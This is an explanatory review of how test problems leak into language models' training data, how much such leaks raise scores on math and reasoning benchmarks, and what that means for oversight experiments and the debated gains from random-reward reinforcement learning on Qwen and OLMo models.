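On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on mysteries that it had never trained on, so memorised answers can't explain most of the gain. Its score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, hardly moved. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalisation*, meaning that the model gets better at one test without getting better at related ones.

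Part of the gain may also come from the teacher, the model that wrote the solutions. Training on exact copies gave a score of 87.1% with solutions from Opus 4.5 and 82.5% in a matching run with solutions from GPT-4.1 mini.

The other tests gave different results. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles brought almost no gain, and one combination of changes lowered the score by more than eight points. On MBPP, exact copies mainly helped with the half of the problems that the model had trained on, while semantic duplicates helped with both halves. These uneven results make it hard to predict how reworded math problems would affect scores.

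The team also tested a more realistic level of contamination. For MBPP, they had estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training texts duplicate a given problem, so they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 scored 69.4% on those mysteries, against 52.5% for a model trained only on clean data. On the other 125 mysteries, the scores were 62.4% and 51.0%. Two Qwen models also improved, by 13 and 15 points on the mysteries they had trained on and by 10 and 11 points on the others.

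These effects are large for a small share of the data, but two details weaken the claim to realism. The dose is based on beginners' programming tasks, which are very common on the web, whereas the search found only a few duplicates of a typical CodeForces problem. Olmo 3 also showed no significant gain after five passes instead of ten. Guessing between two suspects gives 50%, so the model trained on clean data could barely do the task, and some of the improvement may have come from learning how such mysteries work.

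### Evidence from math problems

The best evidence on mathematics comes from NVIDIA, which searched its newest models' post-training data for 30 tests, including MATH-500 but not GSM8K or AIME. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes the three-step search.

1. The program compares each training prompt with each test question in two ways, by shared 8-grams and 13-grams and by embeddings. It embeds short overlapping windows of text, so that a problem buried in a long prompt still stands out.
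2. For each test question, it picks the 20 or so closest prompts and drops those that fall below a minimum similarity.
3. Claude Opus 4.6 reads each remaining pair, labels it and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the training text would give. NVIDIA removes the text if the label counts as contamination and the rating is 3 or more.

The search found matches for a quarter of the MATH-500 problems. Several matches were Chinese translations, and some of these also asked for a quantity derived from the original answer, such as the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. These real examples of the translated and extra-step variants above share almost no n-grams with the English originals. NVIDIA removed them before training.

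A quarter is far more than the 0.6% to 8.2% of MATH-500 that string searches found in the Pile and in web crawls. The figures aren't directly comparable, because post-training data contains many more math exercises than the web does. NVIDIA's labels also include "method leakage", meaning problems with the same method but different numbers or surface details, so the variant with new numbers could count as a match. NVIDIA doesn't say how many of the MATH-500 matches were of this kind.

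NVIDIA measured how much the search misses by disguising test questions in 13 ways and checking which ones it detected. On Terminal-Bench's tasks, shared n-grams alone detected 26% of the disguised versions, embeddings 61% and the judge 88%, with thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms. The three together detected 97% of the paraphrases and 95% of the translations. For the science questions in GPQA Diamond, the figures were 93% and 79%. Math problems are short like GPQA questions, so the GPQA figures are probably the better guide. The search will do somewhat worse in real data, because the judge only checks text that the first two steps pick out.

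Developers add some look-alike problems to the training data on purpose. For Olmo 3, Ai2 generated about 100 new problems modelled on each of the 7,500 examples in the MATH training set, or some 750,000 in total. This is legitimate because the training set is meant for training, and most of the new problems will resemble the variant with new numbers. But the developers of Concise-9B found that some MATH test problems are near-duplicates of training problems. Olmo 3 may have trained on about a hundred close variants of each such test problem, and one or more of them could have the same numbers by chance.

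An experimenter who uses MATH with Olmo 3 should therefore assume that the model was trained heavily on this kind of problem. That could make the student's ability unusually easy to bring out in weak-to-strong training, a worry Burns and colleagues raised about their own models.

### Text that other models wrote

Developers increasingly train open models on text generated by other models, many of which have undisclosed training data. K2-Horizon and Nemotron 3.5 were both trained this way. The math solutions in Nemotron 3.5's training data came from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

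Reworded test problems can reach an open corpus without anyone copying them. Suppose a model has memorised the problem about x and y, and a developer asks it for a new competition problem on sums and products. The model may produce the reworded variant and solve it correctly. The developer then adds this semantic duplicate to the corpus, and there is no source that a filter could have excluded. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) similarly argues that paraphrases, solution fragments and synthetic data can still point to the answer after a developer has deleted the original question.

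How often this happens is unknown. NVIDIA doesn't say whether people or models wrote the translated MATH-500 problems it found. Spiesberger and colleagues expect higher rates of semantic duplicates in closed corpora, partly because many developers now use models to rephrase existing text for more training data, while Olmo 3's corpus contains relatively little rephrased text.

Generated datasets with several solutions per problem also repeat any leaked problem. *Nemotron-Math* (2025) presents 7.5 million solutions that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for about 347,000 problems, 85,000 of them from a forum for discussing competition mathematics. That is about 22 solutions per problem on average, so a leaked problem would appear in the data about 22 times.

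Several models are trained on the same datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports training for five passes over an NVIDIA collection that includes synthetic competition-style problems, and later using part of Ai2's data for Olmo 3. An experimenter who takes the overseer and the subject model from different developers can't assume that they were trained on different problems.

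For an oversight experiment, though, the hidden training data of the model that wrote the text matters only through its effect on that text. If the developer publishes the text, an experimenter can search it like any other. The K2 Team withheld K2-Horizon's midtraining data, so experimenters can't search it. Distillation is a partial exception to the rule that only the text matters. NVIDIA trained the Nemotron 3.5 base models for a trillion tokens to imitate the probabilities that a larger model gave to possible next words. Those probabilities contain information that isn't in the text, and it is unclear whether test content could pass through them.

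### How much openness still allows one to verify

Even with public training data, nobody can prove that a problem is absent in every form. An experimenter can only estimate the presence of semantic duplicates, and the estimate depends on how much text they search, how good the judge is and what they count as the same problem.

The amount of text is the biggest limitation at the moment. If a corpus contains k duplicates of a problem, the chance that a 1% random sample includes at least one of them is

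1 − 0.99^k

A search like that of Spiesberger and colleagues has a 1% chance of finding a duplicate of a problem if the training data contains one, about 10% if it contains ten and 63% if it contains a hundred. Such a search can show that duplicates are common across a whole test, but it can't rule out duplicates of a particular problem.

An experimenter who only needs math problems can do better by searching the most relevant text in full. The math web pages in Olmo 3's pretraining mix make up about 2.6% of the tokens, so embedding all of them would take only two or three times as much work as embedding the 1% sample. Adding the midtraining and post-training data would cover the places where reworded problems are most likely to be. The search would still miss some on ordinary web pages, but few of those should be translations, because Ai2 kept only pages in English. Judging the results takes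 comparatively little work, since 500 test problems with the 100 closest matches for each give a language model 50,000 pairs to check.

This weakens the case for fully open models but doesn't favour closed ones, whose training data also contains semantic duplicates that outsiders can't count. Spiesberger and colleagues looked at the filtering described in nine open and closed model releases. Every method the developers named relied on matching strings. Only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 mentioned a check by meaning, and it gave no details.

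The researchers could find the copied ZebraLogic puzzles, and Ai2 could fix the problem, only because Ai2 had published the data. They warn readers not to conclude that Olmo 3 is unusually contaminated, since that would punish Ai2 for being open and give other developers a reason to keep their data private.

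## Whether a leaked problem raises the score

A test problem can be in a model's training data without changing the model's score. The model may not have retained the problem, may have been able to solve it without having seen it, or may have memorized it in a form the test doesn't elicit. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) therefore separates *exposure*, whether a problem appeared in training, from *effect*, how much that exposure changed the score. Searching the training text can establish exposure but not effect.

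Singh measured the effect on newly written tasks that a model could solve only with private information from its training. He trained adapters (small sets of extra weights added to a model) in pairs, so that each of 2,048 task families was in the training data of only one adapter in the pair. Exposure raised accuracy for both models and both kinds of task he tried, and also helped on reworded versions. Memory helps less in mathematics, where a good model can often solve the problem without it.

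Even when a model has clearly seen test problems, that is little evidence that they raised its score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a base model that was given only one GSM8K test question and wrote out the next two. The model almost certainly trained on a copy of the test file. That training may still not have raised its GSM8K score, as was the case with Olmo 3.

### Olmo 3 with and without the leaks

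Ai2 could measure the effect of leaks directly because it controls the training data. After the search found the leaked problems, Ettinger and colleagues did two midtraining runs of 100 billion tokens each, one with them removed and one with them left in.

The leaks substantially raised the scores on Minerva, a version of the MATH test, and on two reading tests, DROP and SQuAD. Memorised answers may not explain the whole increase, because Ai2 had also removed copies of the tests' training questions, including more than 60,000 from DROP, so the model trained on clean data had less legitimate practice. On some other tests the leaks made no difference. The model solved almost none of a set of LeetCode programming problems in either run, and it was already close to the maximum on an easier, multiple-choice version of SQuAD.

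All of GSM8K had leaked, yet the model scored higher on it when Ai2 removed the leaked problems. Marin, Stanford's fully open model, had already had the same problem. A file with the GSM8K test questions was accidentally included in the midtraining data of the 32-billion-parameter version. That model then scored 54.7% on GSM8K with a widely used testing program, about 22 points below the weakest model in the Marin team's comparison.

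The Marin team attributes the poor score to a difference in format. GSM8K's original solutions repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets, as in 16-7=<<16-7=9>>9. The testing program's prompt includes these brackets, but the leaked copies left them out. After training on the copies, the model assigned very low probability to the bracketed text and did badly on questions presented with it. Its score looked much more reasonable when the team used prompts in the style of the leaked copies, which is good evidence for this explanation.

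The format may not be the only cause, because the model was also weak on MATH, and the team has no reason to think MATH had leaked. A second run with cleaner math data scored 69.1% on GSM8K, but the team had also fixed a data-shuffling fault.

Ettinger and colleagues cite Marin's explanation for their own result. Chance could also have contributed, since they compared only one pair of runs. Two midtraining runs of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 that differed only in random seed scored about 3 points apart on GSM Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K.

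*Hubble* gives experimental evidence that format matters. Its developers added questions from WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test, to the training data, but rewrote some of them as multiple choice. When they tested the model in the original format, it did worse on the rewritten questions than on ones it had never seen, and more copies in the training data lowered its score further.

### Comparing leaked problems with the rest

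Few researchers can afford to train a second model on data without the leaked problems. Most instead compare a model's scores on the leaked problems with its scores on the others, which is fair only if the two groups are equally hard.

*Gaperon* (2025), which presents a set of French-English models, makes such a comparison on HellaSwag, where a model must choose the right continuation of a short text. Many of the items come from the how-to website WikiHow. The Gaperon team found exact matches in OLMo 2's training data for 19% of the WikiHow items, with a median of 12 copies each. OLMo-2-1B scored 76.7% on the matched items and 72.4% on all the WikiHow items.

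Seven other models also did better on the matched items, by 0.5 to 2.6 points. Some of them may have trained on the same web pages, but the matched items may also just be easier. The copies probably account for only part of OLMo 2's 4.3-point lead on these items. HellaSwag also doesn't test mathematics.

The team found 24% of the questions in MMLU, a general knowledge exam, in OLMo 2's training data, against 1% in the first OLMo's. OLMo-2-7B scored 6.2 points higher on the questions found in OLMo 2's data than on the rest. But the gap was 6.4 points for EuroLLM-9B and 8.4 points for Llama-3.1-8B, so there is no sign that OLMo 2 gained more than the other models from having copies of the questions in its training data.

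If the leaked problems are harder than the rest, their difficulty can also hide the effect of the leak. *QEDBENCH* (2026) reports a search of the public internet for 272 university-level proof problems. Human graders' scores for five frontier models did not differ significantly between the problems that were online and those that weren't. The paper attributes this to the long, complete arguments the problems require. That is plausible, but a problem's presence online doesn't show that any of these models trained on it.

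Another mistake is to look only at the problems on which a model improved. *CleanScore* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers leaked 100 GSM8K problems to a model and held back another 100. The model newly solved 25 of the leaked problems in their original wording, and its accuracy on fresh versions of those 25 rose by 40 points. Most of that rise came from selecting those 25 problems, because a model that happens to get a problem right in one wording is more likely to get it right in another. A sounder estimate of the leak's effect is the change in accuracy on all 100 leaked problems minus the change on the 100 held back.

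### How many copies it takes

Planting copies at random avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. In the most relevant experiment for mathematics, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text containing 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, with solutions. Their paper, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, was earlier titled *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*.

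With up to 10 copies of the problems in their training text, the models scored about as badly as those trained on clean text. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum. When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to between 0% and 0.04% at every model size. The models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics from it. But models this small can solve almost no MATH problems anyway, so they had little ability to build on. The much larger Olmo 3 model that Spiesberger and colleagues trained on reworded duplicates improved on some unseen problems.

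Almost every model trained on a single copy had a lower loss on the reference solutions than the team's estimate of the lowest that any amount of clean training could achieve. But the copy didn't help the models solve more problems.

Even for the largest of these small models, 100 copies of the MATH test set (about 1.4 million tokens each) made up about 2% of the training text, which is a very large share. Matching that share in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 86,000 copies. But larger models can memorise a text that makes up a smaller share of their training data, so the threshold for a model like Olmo 3 is unknown.

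Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had found earlier, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, that far fewer copies are enough to raise the score on multiple-choice tests. They planted questions from seven such tests in the training text of small models. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly, by the number of copies in its training text.

| Parameters | No copies | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
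|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

In *Hubble*, a single copy raised accuracy on three tests for models trained on 100 billion tokens. This probably differs from the MATH result because a model can pick the right option from a faint memory of it, but needs a much stronger memory to write out a whole solution. A judge in a debate experiment also picks between options, so it may be affected by fewer copies than a subject model that has to produce a full solution.

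Four copies raised the score of the smallest model in the table by 6 points and that of the largest by almost 16. Studies of natural leaks also suggest that larger models gain more. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that only HellaSwag and the humanities part of MMLU seemed to benefit from contamination, and that the 70-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion one. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* found that larger Llama models usually gained more from the same share of contaminated questions.

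Developers can unintentionally multiply copies of a leaked problem. The Gaperon team hid 35 test questions with their solutions among about 100,000 web documents and ranked everything with the quality filters that developers use to select training text. The filter behind OLMo 2's web data put every hidden MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5%. Keeping only that top 5% would make these questions about 20 times as common in the remaining text. Olmo 3's mix also repeats some web text up to seven times, so a single high-quality page can put seven copies of a problem in the training text.

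### Forgetting, and what post-training brings back

Models forget leaked problems if they later train on enough other text. Bordt and colleagues planted questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model and then continued with clean text. They measured the clean text in multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount, a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. After five Chinchilla amounts of clean text, even questions planted 144 times no longer raised the score.

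The same pattern appeared in a larger model. Adding four copies of each question to the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. Continuing training for 13% of the time that remained in the original run then removed 87% of the gain, leaving about 2 points.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 trained on more than 40 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, so a few copies of a leaked problem early in pretraining probably have little effect on its answers. Leaks in midtraining are more of a concern. In *Hubble*, a model given the planted texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one given them in the last quarter remembered more than one trained on them throughout. After midtraining, the 7-billion Olmo 3 base model trained on only 50 billion more tokens, two thirds of them from the midtraining data. The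 model therefore had little chance to forget any midtraining leak that Ai2's cleaning missed, and may have trained on it again.

Forgetting may also be incomplete. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued pretraining four small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models on 25 billion tokens. In one version, they put five copies each of the GSM8K test set and the programming test MBPP into the first 2 billion tokens. The contaminated Qwen model they tracked at first scored higher on GSM8K than its uncontaminated counterpart, but its lead had almost disappeared by the end of the run.

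The contaminated models' lead returned after post-training, although the post-training data contained no leaks. With either instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, the lead was more than 2 points in all but one case, and as much as 4. After instruction tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on GSMPlus, a set of altered GSM8K problems, so part of the gain was real ability.

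These gaps are small. By the formula that Kocyigit and Yildirim use, the margin of error for a difference between two GSM8K scores is about 4 points for models of middling accuracy, not counting chance differences between training runs. No single gap is convincing, but nearly all of them are in the same direction. The starting models' training data isn't public, so the "clean" versions may have trained on GSM8K too, in which case the experiment understates the effect.

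Schaeffer and colleagues found that instruction tuning can also weaken the effect of a leak. They trained their models further on the MATH training problems. This lowered the loss on the test solutions for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, but raised it for models that had seen more, because the extra training overwrote solutions they had memorised. The two studies differ in dose and timing, which may explain the opposite results. Kocyigit and Yildirim's models saw five copies, followed by 23 billion tokens of other text, and retained only a faint memory of them. Schaeffer's models that got worse had memorised the solutions heavily, so further training could overwrite much more.

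### Whether the solution leaked, and how long it is

A model that recites a memorised solution has to get every token right. If it gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it reproduces a 100-token solution with probability 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37, but a 400-token solution with probability 0.99^400 ≈ 0.02.

In practice a model usually becomes surer as it goes along. Schaeffer and colleagues describe its loss on token t as E + A × t^(−α). E is the level at which the loss settles, A is how much higher it starts, and α is how quickly it falls. The probability of reciting a solution of T tokens is then approximately

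P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1) / (1 − α)]

If E is above zero, the probability that the model completes a solution falls exponentially with the solution's length, so the model almost never completes a long one. With many copies, E is close to zero and α is above 1, so the probability levels off. For example, if E = 0, A = 0.5 and α = 2, it is at least e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61 at any length.

Recitation is also sensitive to temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. When the team raised it from 0 to 1, scores fell by a factor of about 2 for models trained on 10 or fewer copies, and by a factor of up to 40 for heavily contaminated ones. A large drop could therefore be a sign of memorisation. But this check might not work for a capable model, which can memorise just the final answer and work out a solution that leads to it. AIME answers are short, so the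 length of the solutions doesn't prevent this kind of memorisation.

All this assumes that the solution leaked with the question. Schaeffer and colleagues, Bordt and colleagues, and Kocyigit and Yildirim all planted questions together with their answers, so their results are a poor guide to leaks of the question alone. A question alone gives the model no answer to memorize, so its effect should be much smaller. Many of the copies that Xu and colleagues found had no answer, so an experimenter who finds a copy should record whether it includes an answer and whether that answer is correct.

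### Effects on the difference between two conditions

Suppose that a share L of the problems in a debate experiment has leaked, and that the leak raises the judge's accuracy on those problems by e₀ points when it works alone and by e₁ points when it has the debate. Then

observed gain = true gain + L × (e₁ − e₀)

If the leak helps equally in both conditions, both scores are too high but the gain stays the same. If 20% of the problems leaked, and the leak raises the score on those problems by 15 points for the judge alone but only 5 with the debate, the observed gain is 2 points too low. The leak adds less with the debate because the debate would have corrected many of the same mistakes. The earlier formula, in which the gain shrinks by the whole memorised share, is the extreme case where the judge gets every leaked problem right in both conditions.

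Senatorov and colleagues suspect that this kind of shrinkage affected their own results. Their new reasoning methods improved scores on MATH and GSM8K only modestly, and the team suggests that the models were already answering many of the problems from memory. They may be right, but the methods may also be less useful on those tests.

The results on format suggest another way e₀ and e₁ could differ. A judge working alone sees a problem much as it appeared in the training data, while a debate adds a long transcript. If the judge recalls the answer only in the familiar format, the leak helps it only when it works alone, and the debate looks less useful than it is. Experimenters can reduce this risk by keeping the problem's wording and the answer format the same in both conditions. They can also repeat the experiment with a second prompt format and see whether the gain changes.

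For weak-to-strong training, the findings on post-training matter more. All three models in such an experiment are trained further before the test, and this may bring out the effect of a leak that was not visible in the base model. Finding no advantage on the leaked problems in the base model therefore does not show that they are harmless. The experimenter should compare leaked and clean problems again after the training, separately for the student and the ceiling model, because the student's flawed labels and the ceiling model's correct ones may not bring out the effect equally.

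Choosing a supervisor and a student that trained on the same text doesn't make the effects cancel out, because the larger model usually gains more from the same copies. In the earlier constructed example, the supervisor scored 50, the student 62 and the ceiling model 80, which gave a performance gap recovered of 0.40. Suppose that 20% of the problems leaked, and that the leak adds 6 points on those problems for the supervisor and 16 for the two larger models, roughly what four copies did for the smallest and largest models that Bordt and colleagues trained. The scores become 51.2, 65.2 and 83.2, and

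PGR = (65.2 − 51.2) / (83.2 − 51.2) = 14 / 32 ≈ 0.44

The method still looks better than it is, but not nearly as much as in the earlier worst case, where the result was 0.58.

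## Random rewards that improved math scores, and what OLMo models showed about them

A model can seem to learn from an overseer that gives it no information. In 2025, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of Alibaba's open-weight math models, with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21 points. A similar rise under a weak but real overseer therefore doesn't show that the overseer's feedback worked. Nobody outside Alibaba can search the model's training data for the test problems, and researchers still disagree about where the gain came from. They were able to compare it with results from OLMo models, whose training data is public.

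### Training on answers that a program can check

The experiments use reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. Most of them use an algorithm called GRPO, which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. A program gives each answer a reward, normally 1 if the final result matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

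   advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 become advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1. The algorithm then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A rule called *clipping* removes the incentive to change any token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, before the model writes new answers.

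With random rewards, a coin toss replaces the program in step 2. The advantages then average out to zero, even for a good model whose answers are mostly right, because most of the penalised answers are right, as are most of the rewarded ones.

### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 300 steps with five kinds of reward. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 beforehand.

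| Reward | An answer earns it if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Its result matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | It matches the untrained model's most common result in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | It matches a majority result that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss favours it | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts some result in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

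With random rewards, the score rose by 15 to 20 points whether the chance of reward was as low as 0.1%, as high as 70%, or anywhere in between. Only the random reward is strictly uninformative. The wrong labels carry some information, because many are close to the right answer and the model has to reach a clear result to match one.

An experimenter could easily misread these numbers. Suppose they wanted to show that a model can supervise itself by majority vote, and measured success as a share of the gain from correct rewards, much like the performance gap recovered. Majority voting would score 27.1 / 29.1 = 93%, but the coin toss would score 74%. It is fairer to count only what a method adds to the random reward:

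corrected share = (gain with the method − gain with random rewards) / (gain with correct rewards − gain with random rewards)

For majority voting this gives 5.7 / 7.7, or 74%, which is still good. For the format reward it is negative.

The effect was largely confined to Qwen. OLMo 2 7B's scores stayed roughly flat with random and wrong-label rewards and improved significantly only with correct ones. The Llama models' scores mostly stayed flat or fell. Shao and colleagues then tried two published methods for training with little supervision, one that uses majority votes on the test questions and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others. Many papers on weak rewards had tested only or mainly Qwen, so some of their conclusions may apply only to Qwen.

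The AIME results gave an early hint of leakage. On the 2024 exam, random and wrong-label rewards each added 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct ones. On the 2025 exam, which is newer than the models' training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This evidence is only suggestive because each exam has 30 problems, which makes one problem worth 3.3 points.

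Shao and colleagues proposed instead that random rewards encouraged a habit the model already had, writing code in its answers. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output. It was right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with random rewards, it used code in up to 95.6% of its answers. Making the original model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points. OLMo 2 7B never wrote code, and an instruction-tuned version wrote it 98% of the time but did worse with it, so encouraging the habit could not have helped.

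Writing code can't explain all of the gains, though. When the team rewarded only answers without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but the MATH-500 gain from wrong labels remained.

### Completing half-finished questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had memorised the test. They gave models the first part of each question and checked whether the models could complete it word for word. For example, when given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B continued with a different question about divisors.

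The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly when given the first 60% of the question's text. The LiveMathBench version used here is from May 2025, after the Qwen2.5 models came out.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0 | 0.0 |

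Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of these incomplete MATH-500 questions, against 2.4% for Llama. This is very hard to explain unless Qwen's training data contained copies of the test. The amount of text shown matters because the end of a question is often easy to guess. When the models saw 80% of each question, Qwen completed 17% of the 2025 AIME questions and Llama completed 10%, although the exam was too new for either model to have memorised it.

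These results establish exposure, but the leak might still have had little to do with the gain from random rewards. To test that, Wu and colleagues repeated the training on problems that Qwen could not have seen. Their generator, RandomCalculation, builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. One five-step example comes to 8586.00036544592. A model rarely gets every decimal right, so the team gave partial credit for a close result. With a as the model's answer, b as the true value and ε as a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

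reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems and tested it on 300. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and didn't reliably improve performance, and rewarding incorrect answers instead of correct ones quickly ruined it.

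Wu and colleagues conclude that leakage, not mathematical ability, causes the gains on MATH-500. The experiment doesn't establish this, because RandomCalculation also differs from MATH-500 in ways other than being new. Its problems have no words to interpret, its answers have long decimals, and the correct reward gave partial credit. If random rewards work by making the model use a method it is already good at, the model may have no such method for long decimal arithmetic.

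Their account of clipping is more convincing, because it shows how a leak and a quirk of the algorithm could work together. Suppose the model gives a token a probability of 0.85 and the clipping limit is 20%. The upper limit is 0.85 × 1.2 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, but the probability can fall below the lower limit of 0.68. Random rewards push the token up and down equally often. Below 0.68, clipping blocks the downward pushes, but it never blocks the upward ones, so on balance the token becomes more likely. A token at 0.5 can pass both its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, so the two effects roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to produce, whether a memorised answer or the habit of writing code.

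The 2026 revision by Shao and colleagues also makes clipping the main explanation for the gain from random rewards, whereas the first version left the mechanism open. Their evidence is that the gain became unreliable when they turned clipping off. But some runs without clipping still improved by chance, so clipping may not be necessary.

Part of the gain may only make up for a poor prompt. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the question comes in the official chat format, and that much of the gain from training only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to what it could do without that format. Shao and colleagues report that even meaningless placeholder text in the prompt can raise the model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained this way should at least beat the same model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which require no training.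 Oversight experiments need the same precaution, because if a poor prompt makes the starting score too low, any training that fixes the format will look like successful supervision.

### OLMo 2 as a control

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the models, with OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B as controls. They measured *perplexity*, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability, during training with wrong-label rewards. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity fell for the answers but rose for the questions and answers taken together. In OLMo 2 and Llama, both measures rose. The controls also failed the partial-question test.

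The team traced the recall in Qwen to a few of its 28 layers. They treated questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. The trained model scored 98% on these questions in MATH-500. Restoring part of layers 18 to 20 to their state before training cut that to 86%, but hardly affected questions that the model had got right all along. In a later test, the team weakened the suspected memory neurons only when a detector flagged a question. The detector flagged 79 of 128 newly solved MATH-500 questions but none in LiveMathBench or the 2025 AIME.

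This is good evidence that training strengthened something specific to familiar questions. But weakening those neurons undid only 19 of the 128 new successes, so either most of the gain didn't depend on them or the method missed part of the memory. The way the team chose the "leaked" questions is also a problem. The questions in the MATH-500 group were selected because the untrained model had got them wrong, yet it scored 78% on them in the same experiment. It may have got many of them wrong only by chance or because of the prompt.

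Minerva Math raises a further doubt about the leakage explanation. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply under wrong-label rewards. But in the earlier test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen completed the wording of only 0.4% of its questions, about the same as for the new LiveMathBench. Qwen may have memorised the answers without the wording, but a large gain on a test with so little sign of leakage could equally be evidence against leakage.

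OLMo 2 is also a weaker control than it looks. Yan and colleagues infer that it is uncontaminated because it failed to complete questions, but they could have searched its public training text. The Gaperon team found many MMLU questions in its data, so it is not free of contamination in general. OLMo 2 is also far worse at mathematics than Qwen. OLMo 2 7B started at 9.0% on MATH-500, against Qwen's 49.4%, and it got no LiveMathBench questions right after training. Comparing a strong model that saw leaked questions with a weak model that never saw them can't separate the effect of the leak from that of ability.

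### Gains on tasks with no sign of leakage

Ability is the basis of a rival explanation. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a different team, argue that random rewards help when a model already suits the task. They measure this by pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. If a model gets c of n sampled answers right, the estimate for that problem is

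pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. A model can have a low score on single attempts but a high pass@k, which means that it can solve the problems but doesn't do so reliably.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on math problems and on logic puzzles. The table gives the starting scores in per cent and the changes in points. Operation and Counterfactual are parts of KOR-Bench, a set of reasoning puzzles designed to depend little on prior knowledge. SynLogic and BBH test other kinds of reasoning.

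| Test | Qwen: start | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Llama: start | Correct rewards | Random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8 | +30.2 | +16.7 | 32.5 | +6.1 | −5.7 |
| Operation | 27.2 | +55.2 | +26.4 | 60.4 | +15.6 | +8.8 |
| Counterfactual | 17.2 | +62.4 | +13.6 | 86.4 | +2.4 | +0.8 |
| SynLogic | 1.5 | +41.1 | +8.7 | 0.8 | +20.2 | −0.8 |
| BBH | 45.2 | +17.5 | −12.5 | 38.6 | +10.5 | −6.5 |

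Neither model could complete any of the truncated questions from the Operation puzzles, yet random rewards helped both, including Llama. The researchers conclude from this that leakage isn't necessary for the effect.

The explanation fits most of the table, but Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic even though both models were weak at it. Qwen also started far below Llama on Operation, so part of its gain there could come from learning to present its answers properly. The evidence against leakage again comes from a behavioural test, which can miss a paraphrase or an answer that the model memorised without the question's wording.

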